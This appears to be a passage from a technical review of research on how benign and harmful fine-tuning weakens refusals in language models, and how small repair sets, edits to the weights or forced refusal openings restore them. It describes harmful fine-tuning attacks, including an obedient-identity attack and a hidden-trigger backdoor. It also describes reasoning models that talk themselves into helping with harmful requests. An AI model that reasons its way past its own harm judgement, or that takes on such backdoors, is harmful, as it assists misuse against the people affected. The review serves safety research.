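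The first 150 updates on the new people stayed close to the space the old question training had used. During these updates, the gradients for the two tasks pointed in opposite directions, so the updates undid the old task alignment. Later updates, which also had to store new facts, moved into a nearly orthogonal space. The difference was clearest in the input embeddings and the lower layers, which process the text first.

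A short calculation shows why an orthogonal change can leave knowledge intact. Suppose a layer computes Y = WX from its input X, and training adds a change ΔW with WᵀΔW = 0. The output then changes by ΔWX, and

(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0.

The change is at right angles to everything the layer produced before, so the old output is still there with something new added to it. For L such layers with residual connections (each layer adds its result to its input), Zheng and colleagues show that the final output moves by at most

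Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) × the size of the input,

where ε limits the change to each layer's weights and δ limits the weights themselves. Fewer changing layers mean a lower limit, which suggests freezing some of them.

This theory covers stacks of linear layers, which are much simpler than a language model. It also assumes that each change is orthogonal to the existing weights, but the measured angles are between one change and another. So the calculation describes one way knowledge could survive, and the recovery test is better evidence that it did.

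Freezing the lower layers helped. When the bottom seven layers were frozen and training stopped once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, accuracy on the old biography questions ended at 44% instead of 11%. Mixing in 20% of the old data helped much more, leaving accuracy on the old questions at 77%. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom three layers during the attack lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 79.6%, and freezing six lowered it to 1.15%.

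Freezing six layers may have preserved refusals because the lower layers hold the link between harmful requests and refusals, or because the model failed to learn the obedient identity from ten examples. Zheng and colleagues report no separate measure of that learning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds the strongest damage to the internal geometry of refusals in the middle and late layers. The cause could still be lower down, since shifts that begin in the lower layers build up on the way to the output. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, so retraining the output layers alone can recover it. If that holds for refusals, a little retraining should restore them, but such a recovery would mean only that there was little to rebuild.

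### Forgetting that reverses without replay

Old knowledge sometimes returns without retraining on old material. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) showed that a different prompt can restore capabilities that a language model seems to have lost. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the same fine-tuning first hides old facts and later brings them back.

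They pretrained a small Transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half and assigned one half to each group, so people in A and B might come from different sets of cities, for example. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, and never showed it the original people again.

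Recall of group A collapsed to 53% by the 30th update, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new people, and then slowly eroded to 75%. Recall of group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and declined slowly to 94% after 1,000 updates.

These figures are for a model with MLP blocks. In a model without them, recall of A fell further, to 12%, but for 86% of A's facts the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half. Most of the errors occurred because the model ranked answers from the other half above the correct one.

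### A memory of keys and values

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, an associative memory, in which each fact links a key (the subject) to a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to that fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about where people were born, for instance, share their wording and differ in the name. A matrix W₁ turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales the state to a fixed length, and a second matrix W₂ turns the result into a probability for each answer.

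When the model learns a new fact, gradient descent changes W₁ so as to reduce the error on that fact. Since every fact goes through W₁, the old hidden states move as well, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the new one. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this overlap is close to α for every pair of keys. An old state hₐ therefore moves at the rate

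dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All the old states shift together at a speed proportional to α, and if the keys have nothing in common, the shift disappears.

The average error is large because all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, while the model's first guesses are spread over both. Every new fact therefore pushes the model towards the same half, which gives that half an advantage on every old fact too. In the simple model, recall of A fell to 17%, although the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 93% of A's facts. If the new answers come from both halves, most of the push cancels out.

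Normalization later causes the shift to reverse. The rescaled state has a fixed length, so a larger shared part shrinks the individual part that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and the shift weakens them. Gradient descent then reduces the shift, and the old states also recover because they share it.

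Palit and colleagues express this in one equation. If s is the size of the shift, σ the size of the individual part and d the number of dimensions,

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favors the correct new answers, and γ_ind measures how much the individual parts do. γ_sh soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can select one half of the vocabulary but not an answer within it. γ_ind starts negative, which makes the shift grow, then turns positive as the model learns the new facts, which makes the shift shrink. Without normalization, the γ_ind term vanishes, and in the simulations this made the collapse permanent.

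The slow erosion happens instead because the individual parts of two keys are not exactly perpendicular, so each new fact also gives each old state a small push that differs for every pair. These pushes do not depend on how far a state has already drifted, so nothing pulls it back. The drift accumulates as long as the new facts still produce errors, and it moves old facts towards the answers of new facts with similar keys. When the model got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key.

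In a simulation directly relevant to small repair sets, Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into every batch of fine-tuning and measured recall of the other 112. At the lowest point of the collapse, this replay raised recall from 17% to 50%, because it counteracted a shift that all the facts share. At the end of training the gain was much smaller, from 54% to 62%. A few examples can therefore reduce forgetting caused by the shared shift, even for facts they never mention, but they do little for facts that have drifted individually.

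### Removing the shift from trained models

If a common shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should bring the old facts back. In the Transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in answer scores across all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%, leaving only the slow erosion. They also varied the learning rate and batch size in the version without MLP blocks. The lowest point came anywhere from update 34 to update 100, but the model always knew 36–44% of the new facts by then. The recovery thus follows the learning of the new facts, as the simple model predicts, rather than the number of updates.

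They then tracked 422 real facts in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text, which recalled 87% of them. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on invented people and on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. They couldn't average over similar questions with this model, so they edited the weights. They removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, because it should carry most of the shared shift. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size.

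| New facts | Updates | Recall of old facts | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

For facts about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered by itself. For facts about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact, but the edit still restored most of it. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never reverses the shift. If they are right, knowledge may still be stored even when recall never recovers by itself.

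At 400 updates, the edit cut recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for invented people and from 100% to 66% for products. It also moves the weights part of the way back to where they were before fine-tuning, so the team checked whether it only undid some of the training. They found that it does more than that. When the unedited model had learned 34% of the product facts, it recalled 73% of the old facts, while an edited model at the same level recalled 88%.

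Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differ in more ways than the one they stress. The mechanism also doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw. In that study, the new people's answers came from the same pools as the old people's, and Palit and colleagues found only slow forgetting under that condition. Palit and colleagues suggest only that the common shift may be one concrete form of lost task alignment.

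### From facts to refusals

Forgetting in these experiments combines a fast loss of access to all old items, which training can reverse, with a slow, lasting loss of individual items. If refusals are forgotten in the same way, brief fine-tuning on replies that all open with a phrase such as "Of course" would push the model towards compliance on all harmful requests at once. Training on a small repair set of refusals would counter this shared shift and restore most of the refusal behavior, including on topics the set leaves out. After longer fine-tuning, the model would also have lost its refusals to some kinds of request individually, and a small repair set would no longer restore those.

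This transfer is a hypothesis, since Palit and colleagues studied only facts. Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal survived beneath a stronger compliance signal, which would fit a common shift. But refusals largely share one answer, unlike facts, so their return is weaker evidence of what the model had stored.

Two repair methods come closer to testing the idea on refusals. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) removes the part of a fine-tuning update that resembles random noise. The researchers chose the cut-off without safety data, yet the repair restored refusals that fine-tuning had weakened in Llama models. This supports the view that something survives fine-tuning. It gives little support to the common shift as the cause of the weakening, because Palit and colleagues restored facts by removing the *strongest* direction of the update, while this repair removes the diffuse remainder.

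*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) concludes that the original model's safety behavior stays "geometrically accessible" after fine-tuning. Its evidence includes a correlation of 0.996 between the original model's losses on harmful examples and the restored model's losses after three steps of repair. This correlation alone can't show that refusals have returned, because a correlation doesn't change when every loss shifts by the same amount. It could stay high even if the restored model had become more willing to comply with every harmful example to the same degree.

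A more direct test would be to take a chat model whose refusals were weakened by fine-tuning, remove the strongest direction of the fine-tuning update, and see whether the model refuses again without training on any safety examples. As with OLMo, the researcher would have to compare edited and unedited models at equal performance on the new task, because subtracting any part of the update also moves the weights partway back toward their safety-trained values.

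## Restoring refusals after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of re-alignment after ordinary fine-tuning. Ten safety examples restored refusals that 100 benign examples had weakened, and 50 were enough after 5,000 benign examples. The researchers conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the structure behind refusals in the model and disrupts only its connection to the output. Their results show that re-alignment takes few safety examples, but the evidence that the structure survives is weaker, partly because models that never had safety training pass some of the same tests.

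### Damage and repair

Guo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The larger set paired harmful requests from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with refusals written by GPT-4o. Either amount of extra training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI to 0%.

They then fine-tuned every version on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, a similar public collection. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning on Alpaca, averaged over two seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

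| Version | ASR before | ASR after 100 | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
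| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Extra safety training gave little protection. Only the Llama copy trained on 10,000 safety examples did clearly better than the released model after 100 benign examples, and it lost most of that advantage after 5,000 benign examples. Fine-tuning on Dolly did similar damage, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 65–80% after 100 examples. Guo and colleagues also safety-trained one Llama copy with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, but its ASR still rose from 0% to 67%. Even the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety raised the ASR to 53–71%.

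In five of the six versions, the ASR was lower after 5,000 benign examples than after 100. The ASR therefore barely distinguishes brief fine-tuning from fine-tuning on fifty times as many examples, so measuring how much training it takes to restore refusals could add information.

After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000, Guo and colleagues report that 50 safety examples were enough, but they don't give the resulting ASR. The benign data grew 50-fold between the two experiments while the safety data grew only 5-fold, which suggests that the amount of safety training needed rises slowly with the amount of benign fine-tuning. The number of updates rose from 25 to 1,250 for the benign fine-tuning and from 10 to 35 for the safety training.

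But neither the main text nor the appendix reports a repair set of any other size, so ten and 50 are only upper limits on the number of examples needed. That number may have grown 50-fold, from one after the brief fine-tuning to 50 after the long one, or it may not have grown at all, if ten would have been enough both times.

Comparing the ten repair examples with the 256 used for the extra safety training also doesn't show that repair takes 96% fewer examples than teaching a model to refuse in the first place. 256 is the size of the set that Guo and colleagues chose, not the smallest set that works, and the released models they trained on it already had safety training.

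In the versions with 10,000 safety examples, repair with 50 examples lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 66% to 56% in Llama and from 79% to 66% in Qwen. Most other scores changed little. None of these tests measures whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, because the usual scoring compares the probabilities of fixed answers and doesn't involve a written reply. Needless refusals should be checked separately, since they can change independently of refusals of harmful requests. In one model in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuning left the refusal rate on harmful requests at 100% but raised needless refusals from 2.8% to 15.6%.

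### General damage and the fine-tuning method

Full fine-tuning weakened the model's general abilities as well as its refusals. In the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, MMLU accuracy fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after 100 benign examples and to 30.6% after 5,000, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When a model has deteriorated that much, we can't attribute its harmful answers to lost safety training alone.

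Qwen lost refusals with less damage to its general ability. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the copy with 256 safety examples answered 72.4% of harmful requests but lost only three points on MMLU. Similarly, LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised the ASR of the corresponding Llama copy to 58.8%, while MMLU fell only to 64.5%. Fifty safety examples repaired this model too, and MMLU rose by a point. Because the model otherwise worked well, the small number of examples needed to repair it is better evidence about refusals specifically.

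LoRA fine-tuning on only 100 examples did far less harm, both to the released Llama model and to the others. The attack success rate reached 24.5% and 11.0% in the two Llama copies with extra safety training and at most 4.5% in Qwen. The ten examples repaired damage from full fine-tuning at a fairly high learning rate.

The 50-example repair restored refusals but not general knowledge. The Llama copy that had dropped to 30.6% on MMLU scored 32.7% after the repair. Refusals were much easier to restore than knowledge. We would expect this if fine-tuning had only suppressed refusals, but also if refusing is easier to learn than the contents of MMLU.

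To test whether refusals are unusually fragile, Guo and colleagues trained other copies of the models on science questions and on news articles before fine-tuning them on 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, much less than refusals did. But Llama had already scored 92.6% before its science training, so the test mostly measured an ability it already had and is a poor comparison for safety training. The news articles are a better comparison in Qwen's case, because training on them raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4. Benign fine-tuning then lowered the score to 37.9, erasing about a fifth of the gain. This supports the view that refusals are more fragile than some other things a model learns late, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

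### Starting the answer with a refusal

Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without any training. They began each answer with a fixed opening, such as "I'm sorry", and let the weakened model continue. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the copy with 10,000. They argue that because the opening contains no knowledge about safety, the model must still have had whatever it needed to refuse.

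But refusal openings also worked on the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, which included Gemma-7B as well as Llama-2. The Gemma-7B base model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of requests without an opening, and to between 1.0% and 14.1% with one, depending on which of five openings was used. Guo and colleagues used different models and openings, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the base models responded to the openings at least as strongly as the Llama copy with 256 safety examples did. The test therefore mainly detects an ability that comes from pretraining.

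The two Llama copies started from the same released model and went through the same benign fine-tuning. With the same kind of opening, the copy with less safety training still answered a third of the harmful requests, while the copy with more answered almost none. The extra safety training seems to have left something that helps the model keep to a refusal. Finding out how much of this is due to safety training would require giving the same openings to a never-aligned reference model after the same fine-tuning.

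### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues explain both the collapse and the easy repair by what they call output routing. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to represent harmful content, and its last layers learn during safety training to turn that representation into a refusal. Benign fine-tuning disrupts this step but leaves the representation intact. They support this with three measurements, all on the Llama model.

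One is Fisher sharpness, which measures how sensitive an answer is to small changes in the weights. For a block of weights b and N examples, they computed

F_b = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the target answer. For harmful requests, the target was a refusal. The sharpness λ is the largest eigenvalue of F_b, and moving the weights a small distance α in the corresponding direction should change the model's behavior by about ½λα². After 100 benign examples, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output weights, while in most middle layers it fell. In a copy trained on science questions, sharpness for the correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes the last step towards refusal unstable while disturbing other knowledge less.

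Much of the increase has a simpler explanation. The gradient is small when the model already gives the target answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. With only two possible next words, its squared size is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the target, so it grows 100-fold if p falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely should therefore raise this kind of sharpness, whatever happens to the structure behind them. The same effect would help explain why safety training had earlier lowered the sharpness roughly 100-fold, especially since the 100 test examples came from the safety-training set. It doesn't explain why the middle layers and the last layer changed in opposite directions, so the location of the change remains informative.

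Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare refusal and compliance scores layer by layer. They define the refusal margin as the highest refusal score minus the highest compliance score. The margin became positive near the output in the safety-trained model but stayed negative after benign fine-tuning, even though the refusal score still rose.

Guo and colleagues ran this measurement only on harmful requests. Without harmless ones for comparison, we can't tell whether the rising refusal score is a response to harm or a general rise in the scores of common opening words. In their study of base models and their post-trained versions, Weng and colleagues counted only refusal scores that rose more on harmful than on harmless requests, and they compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of control words. In the base models, the MLP blocks favored refusal words over control words by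 a factor of only 1.10. After post-training the factor was 4.20, and the last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the push towards refusal, up from 23%. These results support the idea that training builds refusal largely near the output. Repeating Weng and colleagues' measurement on models weakened by benign fine-tuning would show how much of that late push survives, which Guo and colleagues' scores don't show.

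The remaining tool is activation patching, the copying of internal states between the safety-trained and the weakened model. For each layer, Guo and colleagues calculated

effect = (patched margin − weakened margin) / (safety-trained margin − weakened margin),

so an effect of 1 means that the copied state fully restores the preference for refusing. Copying in the opposite direction removed the preference from the safety-trained model. The effect of 0.969 at the last layer can't show that the weakened model kept anything, because the copied state already contains the intact model's decision.

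Results from the earlier layers are more informative because the weakened model must still do the rest of the computation. The effect was smaller there. If the weakened model's later layers could still turn a healthy internal state into a refusal, copying such a state into an earlier layer should have worked better. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the damage is than of what survived. It also changed only one token position, and later layers could still draw on the unpatched states of the request, which may have reduced the effect.

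*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. If refusals returned, that would show that the fine-tuned model can still respond to the direction, but it would leave the same question open because the direction came from the original model.

### Harmfulness probes before and after fine-tuning

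Cao and colleagues read each fine-tuned model's own activations instead of importing states. They took eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on three datasets of everyday or coding instructions and two of mathematics or medical questions. Most runs used LoRA, and 18 changed all the weights. The runs produced 138 fine-tuned models, 84 of which answered harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than before.

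Cao and colleagues fitted each original model's probes to 864 harmful and harmless requests and tested them on 576 others. To measure how well a probe separated the two kinds of request, they used

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation.

At the last token of the request, d′ in every fine-tuned model was between 97% and 113% of its original value. Fine-tuning had moved the activations considerably without blurring the distinction that d′ measures.

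The separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank at the last token before the answer. In the models with weakened refusals, a probe using the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It misclassified no harmless requests. The representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed in place.

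Some drift at this token is expected because fine-tuning on new answers directly trains the position that produces an answer's first word. To estimate how much, Cao and colleagues fitted another probe to an unrelated property, whether a request was longer than usual. The length probe kept 72% of its separation in models that still refused and 58% in those with weakened refusals. The harmfulness probe kept 87% and 38%, so the loss of refusals coincided with a change specific to harm.

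The drift also predicted which requests a model would answer. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful request, the harmful requests that weakened models refused had a median of 0.62 just before the response, compared with 0.39 for those they answered. At the end of the request, the ones they answered were still at 0.95. In the original models, the same probe barely predicted which requests the weakened models would later answer.

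In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, most of the drift happened early. After 25 of 200 updates, the separation before the answer had fallen to a median of 50%, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the drift having helped cause the rise in compliance, but doesn't establish that it did.

Their measurements partly support the output-routing account. The request can still be read as harmful, and the change appears just before the answer, most strongly in the outputs of the MLP blocks. But the change begins before the last layer. The models that lost refusals diverged from those that kept them between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Benign fine-tuning seems to alter more of the processing that leads to refusal than Guo and colleagues'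 account suggests.

The information about harmfulness preserved at the request seems to predate safety training, as Weng and colleagues' tests of base models already suggested. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in three other base models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Their probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 91–94% of the time in the base models, compared with 95–98% in the chat models built from them.

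### Whether fine-tuning overwrites recognition as well

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, claim by contrast that fine-tuning text models overwrites both their detection of harm and their refusals. They fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions, using only harmless recordings. In one of them, Kimi-Audio, the attack success rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1% when the recordings were those closest in meaning to harmful requests. Because fine-tuning left the component that encodes sound unchanged, they describe these audio models as still detecting harm but no longer refusing.

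They did not measure the part of the claim about text models, but cite earlier papers for it. One of these, the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, did not test what caused the loss of refusals. Cao and colleagues cite the claim and directly contradict it, since recognition of harm at the end of the request survived in all 138 of their text models.

Roh and colleagues' comparison with text doesn't support the claim either. They fine-tuned two of their models on transcripts of the recordings. In Audio Flamingo 3, this preserved the refusal signal in the late layers. In one condition, the transcripts lowered the ASR from 7.7% to 2.1%, while the recordings had raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts weakened the refusal signal more than the recordings did. Neither result shows that a model stopped recognizing harm. The Qwen measurement is also fragile, because the researchers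 defined the refusal direction by comparing 519 requests that the original model refused with only one that it answered.

### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason step by step can weaken refusals too, even when the training data contain only mathematics, science or code. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that this training masks safety behavior without removing it. They studied two smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On one collection of harmful requests, changing the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29% to 1% in both models. On another, the same method lowered the rate only from 33% to 17% in one model and from 45% to 23% in the other. It also reduced each model's accuracy on school mathematics by 11 points.

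Li and colleagues then deleted the weights that mattered most for reasoning but not for safe answers. This made harmful answers much rarer, but deleting a random 20% did not. Unlike activation patching, this method uses nothing from an intact model. However, they chose which weights to spare using safe answers based on AdvBench, one of their two test sets. A larger problem is that, by their own description, the DeepSeek-derived models did not start from safety-trained models. The safe behavior that reappeared may therefore have come from pretraining or from DeepSeek-R1's answers rather than from earlier safety training.

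*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) includes reasoning models built from safety-trained ones. The safety-trained models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the reasoning models answered 60–95%. The reasoning models still labeled 95–99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly. In many cases they reasoned their way into helping. One model, asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, speculated that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses.

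When Yong and Bach included 50 safety examples in the reasoning training, the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. The 50 examples are not a re-alignment cost, because they prevented the loss of refusals rather than repairing it. In another experiment, Yong and Bach took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 reasoning examples and, just after it had produced an excuse for complying, adjusted its activations to strengthen the signal that the request was harmful. This restored refusals without retraining, which suggests that in this model a strong enough harm signal still led to refusal. However, the adjustment changed every layer, so it may also have pushed the output towards refusal directly.

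## Restoring refusals after harmful fine-tuning, and how the two compare

Zhang and colleagues found that one safety example restored refusals in models that had answered nearly every harmful request after harmful fine-tuning. The same example also repaired models fine-tuned only on ordinary data, even though harmful fine-tuning usually weakens refusals far more than benign fine-tuning does. But no repair set can be smaller than one example, so we can't tell from this result which kind of fine-tuning erased more of the safety training.

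### Repair with a single example

Zhang and colleagues considered a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of whom may want to weaken its refusals. They trained three chat models on several kinds of harmful data. The simplest set had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another gave the model an obedient identity, similar to the one Zheng and colleagues reversed with ten examples, and another taught it to comply when a request contained a hidden trigger. They also fine-tuned the models on three ordinary tasks: writing SQL queries, solving school mathematics problems and summarizing dialogues.

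Each repair trained the model for ten epochs on one example, a question about getting past a system's security checks followed by a short refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
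| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Obedient identity | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| SQL with 100 harmful examples | 96.7% → 0.0% | 98.2% → 17.0% | 99.4% → 10.3% |
| SQL | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

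Models fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples ended up almost the same after repair as those fine-tuned on 100. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and the repair converged within ten epochs each time. It also converged within ten epochs for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 after training on 100 harmful examples.

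The repair also worked on requests unlike the repair example. After training with the hidden trigger, Llama answered 92.7% of the harmful requests that contained it. After the repair, it answered none of them, even though the repair example had no trigger. In another test, the harmful data included the repair example's own question with a harmful answer, and the repair still lowered Llama's ASR from 95.8% to 0%.

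The repair hardly changed performance on the ordinary tasks. Llama scored 98.3 on SQL before and after, and Mistral went from 85.6 to 85.4. Most of the drop in ASR came from the first safety example. Larger repair sets reduced ASR little further and began to lower the SQL score.

### How much depends on the example

Besides restoring refusals, Zhang and colleagues' search for the repair example aimed to protect the ordinary task. Roughly, it minimized

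D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned, repaired) on the ordinary task,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ.

Other examples worked less well. The team tried 14 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three general refusals left an ASR of 0.0% to 0.3%, while a refusal about malware left 16.4% and one about personal financial advice left 15.2%. The choice of example could change this model's ASR by 16 points, whereas a tenfold increase in harmful data changed ASR by less than one point in the models in the table.

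It isn't clear what makes an example good. "General" is a loose label, since the best example was about computer security, a subject close to malware. A search of public safety datasets selected an even odder example, a vague request to hear something bad with the reply "I don't understand what you're asking for." Training on that exchange for ten epochs brought the harmfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 95.5% to 0%.

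That reply doesn't decline anything or make any judgement about harm. It may have worked because the model's old refusals were only suppressed, and a slight push away from answering brought them back. Or the model may have learned to say it doesn't understand, which a judge of harmful content would also count as safe. To tell which happened, we would need to read the repaired model's replies and see how it responds to harmless requests with similar wording.

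### The low-rank gradient

Zhang and colleagues explain the small cost by the shape of the safety gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly make the refusal more probable. For each weight matrix the gradient is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The share of the gradient in the k strongest directions is

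(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (the sum of all σᵢ²).

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest directions held 92% of the gradient, although a matrix in that model can have thousands. In the other three open models tested, the share was between 86% and 95%. Adding only these 20 directions to a weakened model's weights restored its refusals.

The team also compared a single example's gradient with the average gradient over all 256 candidates. For the three general refusals, the overlap between the gradients' main directions was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that they span the same space. A single example therefore moves the weights within much the same space as the whole set would.

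A low rank is not surprising for one short example, however. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens t and δₜ is the error signal at each token. Every term has rank one, so an example with 40 tokens can't produce a gradient with a rank above 40, whatever its subject. Zhang and colleagues give no corresponding figures for examples unrelated to safety.

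The gradient overlap between examples is more informative, because it depends on what the examples have in common. But refusals share much of their wording, and that alone would make their gradients similar. A model learning to refuse for the first time would probably show the same overlap. The overlap can therefore explain why one refusal example can replace many, but we can't use it to determine whether earlier safety training is still in the weights.

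### The convergence bound

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of updates that a repair should take. Let the loss gap be the difference between the model's current loss on the safety data and the lowest loss it could reach. The proof assumes that the curvature of the loss is at most ℓ and is concentrated in about r directions. It also assumes that the gradient stays large while the gap is large:

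½ × (size of the gradient)² ≥ μ × gap,

for some positive constant μ. If the step size η is no more than 1/(ℓr), each update of plain gradient descent then leaves at most a fraction 1 − μη of the gap. After t updates,

gap after t updates ≤ (1 − μη)ᵗ × starting gap ≤ e^(−μηt) × starting gap.

With the largest allowed step, η = 1/(ℓr), the gap is sure to fall to a tolerance ε after

t = (ℓr/μ) × ln(starting gap / ε)

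updates. The number of updates grows with the logarithm of the starting gap, so doubling the gap always adds the same number of updates.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithm is ln 100 = 4.61 for a starting gap of 1 and ln 400 = 5.99 for a gap of 4, so closing the larger gap takes only 30% more updates. If the loss is an average per token and can fall close to zero, a gap of 1 means the model gives each token of the refusal a typical probability of 37%, and a gap of 4 means less than 2%. If each update halved the gap, the milder case would take seven updates and the far more severe one would take nine.

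The bound therefore predicts that re-alignment cost barely depends on the size of the damage. This agrees with the convergence tests, in which the repair took at most ten epochs even with a hundred times more harmful data.

For the same reason, savings can understate how much of the safety training remains. Suppose a weakened model starts with a gap of 1 and a never-aligned reference starts with a gap of 4. If both follow the formula with the same constants, the weakened model needs only 23% fewer updates (1 − 4.61/5.99), even though it could still have most of its original preference for refusing.

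The formula is a limited guide to re-alignment cost. It bounds the loss on the repair examples, not the ASR on new requests, and it doesn't give the number of examples a repair needs. The constants ℓ, r and μ may also change as fine-tuning damages a model. They multiply the whole expression, so if fine-tuning made ℓr/μ ten times larger, the re-alignment cost would also rise tenfold. Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the gradients were, but they didn't estimate ℓr/μ for models with different amounts of damage.

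### Benign and harmful damage in one study

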